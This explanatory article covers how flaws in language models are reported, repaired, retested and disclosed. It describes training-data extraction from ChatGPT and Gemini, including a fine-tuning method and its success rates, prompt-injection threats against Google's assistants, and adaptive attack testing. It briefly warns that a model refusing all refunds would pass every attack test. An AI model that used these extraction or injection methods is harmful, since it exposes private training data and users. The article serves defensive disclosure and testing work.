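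A later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), supports this distinction. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make models continue a text instead of holding a conversation. Copied text rose from 0.08% of GPT-3.5's output to 16.9%. The method also worked on GPT-4, which the original attack had not affected. A filter for the original prompt could not have stopped the new attack, which didn't use that prompt. The most effective fine-tuning examples were passages the researchers had extracted with the first attack, so data leaked before a repair can help an attacker afterwards.

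The original attack had not worked on any other commercial model that the team tested in 2023. Google released its Gemini models after the paper appeared, and the researchers found that these also revealed training data, though rarely. Gemini 1.5 Pro abandoned its task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the text it then produced was copied from training data. The researchers traced the copied text to 23 documents, at a cost of $113. Google had therefore released a model with a much weaker form of the same kind of vulnerability, although several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. The results don't show whether Google had taken precautions that kept the leak small.

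### Sending one report to every affected developer

In March 2025, 34 authors from AI, security, law and policy proposed a reporting system for cases like this, summarised in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). People who find a flaw would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw, names the policy it violates and, for harmful outputs, states how often they occur. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as security ones, allow anonymous reports, and protect researchers who follow the rules.

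A new Disclosure Coordination Center would forward each report to everyone who might need to act, including data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set a publication date and handle requests for more time. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that organisations could subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report about Llama 3.3.

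By the second half of 2026, developers and governments had adopted these ideas only in part.

| Proposal | What existed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard flaw report | FLARE-AI, a free online form with six required fields and up to 30 in total |
| Wider disclosure programmes | Uneven coverage; three of the 12 systems surveyed accepted anonymous reports |
| A body that routes reports to all affected developers | A trial version of routing in FLARE-AI; a US clearing house mainly for software vulnerabilities |

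FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, came out of consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Someone who finds a flaw fills in one form and chooses who should receive the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But the version they released on 1 July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

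In their survey, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. This suggests that finders can't rely on companies to pass reports on. Reporting forms also differ widely. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only two systems include a question about whether the finder has already made the flaw public or is about to, although recipients consider this information essential for deciding what to handle first.

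FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send but cannot make anyone act on them. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's service, though these flaws most need routing.

The American clearing house, Gold Eagle, is backed by an established reporting platform called VINCE. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government operates VINCE with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and that anyone can submit a vulnerability. Gold Eagle focuses heavily on open-source software, whose volunteer developers complain of a flood of AI-written bug reports. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes rather than replacing them. Gold Eagle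 could presumably handle a flaw like the one in Cline's release system, but a report that several chatbots give dangerous medical advice would fit less well.

FLARE-AI could also overload developers with bug reports. If one click can notify dozens of developers, each will receive more reports about flaws that don't affect its products, and someone will have to check them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes an alternative in which the finder sends the report to an independent body, such as the Software Engineering Institute, which then coordinates with the affected companies. This would reduce duplicate work if the coordinator had enough staff to test the claims.

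### How far each repair reaches

Developers can respond to a flaw in four main ways.

| Repair | Whom it protects | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a hosted service | Everyone who uses the service, immediately | Until attackers find something the filter misses | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Retraining | All users of the hosted model, or those who download the new version | Can cover unfamiliar attacks, but further training may undo it | Takes longer and may change other behaviour |
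| Change in the application | Users of that product | As long as the rule covers the dangerous action, whatever the model does | Each company has to make its own change |
| Withdrawal | Everyone on a hosted service, but nobody who runs a copy | Until the service returns | Users lose the product |

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers send requests to it over the internet. When the provider adds a filter or replaces the model, every customer's next request goes to the repaired system. Customers don't have to install anything or know about the flaw. However, if the provider lets a customer stay on an older version, that customer may miss a fix made by retraining the model.

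*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 threats from prompt injection against Google's assistants. The researchers reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. Google repaired the assistants and says its countermeasures reached all users before the researchers published. The researchers had also asked several Google employees to alert the right people to the report, so even at a large company, using the official channel alone may not be enough.

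A company that releases a model's parameters, or weights, gives up this control. Anyone who downloads the file can run it offline and share it. The developer can publish a repaired version and withdraw the old one, but it cannot change the copies on other people's machines, and it may not know who has them. Users can also keep the old version because its safeguards are weaker.

Fine-tuned models can inherit a flaw from the original model, which makes it harder to repair everywhere. A company that fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the repaired one and test the result again. Hugging Face reportedly hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Some of their makers will have moved on to other projects and will never update them.

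One advantage of released weights is that the companies running them can repair a flaw without waiting for the original developer. They can retrain their copy, add a filter or restrict what the application may do, provided that they hear about the flaw and have the staff to do the work. A customer of a hosted service can usually change only its own application.

The repairs work best together. The shop's provider could filter the reported message within hours while it prepares a retrained model, and the shop could keep its £50 limit in case both fail.

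### Retesting the class as well as the example

After the repair, the shop's testers should first repeat the message that worked in three out of 20 attempts. Another 20 attempts may not be enough, because three successes are too few to estimate the original rate precisely. If the true rate was 5%, even an unrepaired model would have about a 36% chance of paying no refund in 20 attempts.

This test covers only one message, however many times it is repeated. Suppose the provider trained the model to reject 50 reported messages, and all of them now fail. The shop then asks a tester who has not seen those messages to write 100 new ones based on the same trick. If the new messages succeed 12% of the time, compared with 15% for similar messages before the repair, the model has mostly learned to recognise the original 50, and a report based only on those would have recorded a complete success.

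Testers can check whether the class of flaw remains after a repair by rewording the attack, translating it and delivering it by another route, such as a document instead of a chat message. They should keep some of these attacks secret from the people making the repair. They also need an attacker who knows about the repair and adapts to it. They should send harmless requests too, because a model that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests.

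A model's improved resistance to one kind of attack can hide greater vulnerability to another. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from Google, found that the company's Gemini 2.0 models resisted some kinds of prompt injection better than the previous generation. But the success rate of TAP, an automated attack, was already very high against Gemini 1.5 Flash and rose by 16.2% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

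Testers also have to keep retesting after a repair, because a later update can bring the flaw back. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The old versions serve as a control. If an attack fails on the new model but still works on the old one, the new model has probably improved. If it fails on both, the attack software may have stopped working.

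### Who has a duty to act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest testing duties on upstream developers. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on their models.

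Article 55 would not necessarily lead a provider to look for the shop's problem, because forbidden £50 refunds are unlikely to count as a systemic risk. An upstream developer also cannot test every product that its customers might build. Companies that modify a model know their own product but may know little about how the model works or how its developer trained it.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider three ways to deal with this split. They define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model, including by building software around it. Under this definition, the shop would probably count.

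Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. This would put the duty on whoever made the change. But there are thousands of downstream developers, from individuals to multinationals, and a rule that a bank could easily follow might ruin a two-person business. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit direct duties to developers who can raise risk to an unacceptable level.

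Lawmakers could instead make upstream developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification, for instance by limiting what customers can change. This involves far fewer companies, and it suits hosted models, where the provider controls the fine-tuning service, better than released weights. But it could lead developers to forbid harmless changes, and if their precautions failed, the regulator might be unable to act against the company whose change caused the problem.

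The remaining option is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify how the law on compensation for harm applies, without adding new regulation. That keeps the rules simple but may do too little. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both groups now, some duties concerning modifications in any regulation of upstream developers, and targeted downstream rules if these prove insufficient. This order seems sensible because they found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused real harm. They acknowledge that such cases are hard to prove, since reporters rarely say whether anyone had modified the model.

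The AI Act may already cover some downstream developers, because it recognises that fine-tuning can create a new model. In 2025, however, the EU's AI Office expected very few of them to fall under the rules for model providers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also has rules on reporting vulnerabilities and incidents. According to the September 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, these were becoming binding that month, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. They cover vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, so a red team's private finding would not normally trigger them.

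### When to publish

Nasr and colleagues gave two main reasons for publishing the ChatGPT attack. They thought publishing was safe after OpenAI had had 90 days to respond. They also wanted to warn companies against training models on private data without extreme safeguards, and a private report to OpenAI would not have reached those companies.

Delaying disclosure also protects users less when a flaw is easy to find. In early August 2023, before OpenAI received the report, several other people independently discovered the prompt's strange effect on ChatGPT. They didn't realise that the output contained training data, but somebody else might have.

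The case for withholding details is strongest when an attack is easy to copy, could do serious harm and has no fix. Longpre and Appel point out that early disclosure is riskier when many systems share a flaw, because one developer's fix leaves the others exposed. A coordinator can reduce this risk by warning the other developers privately, but each additional recipient could leak the details.

Whether publishing a flaw leads to fewer attacks than staying silent can depend on what attackers already know. Suppose 200 companies run their own copies of a flawed model. If the finder stays silent, 10% of them learn of the flaw privately and protect themselves, and the other 180 each suffer two successful attacks a year, or 360 in total. If the finder publishes, 60% protect themselves and the other 80 each suffer five, or 400 in total, so silence is slightly better. But if attackers already know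 about the flaw and would make four successful attacks a year on each unprotected company even without publication, silence leads to 720 attacks and publication to 400.

People who find a flaw can describe the weakness, the affected models and the measured success rates without releasing a working prompt. This gives companies enough information to restrict their applications, but a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct the prompt, and other researchers will find the result harder to check.

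Publication may also be the only way to get a response, as Khan's experience with Cline suggests. A developer that is working on a repair has a better claim to extra time than one that doesn't answer. But when a model's weights have been released, waiting until every copy is safe would mean never publishing, so the deadline should depend on how long the companies that run those copies need to protect their applications.
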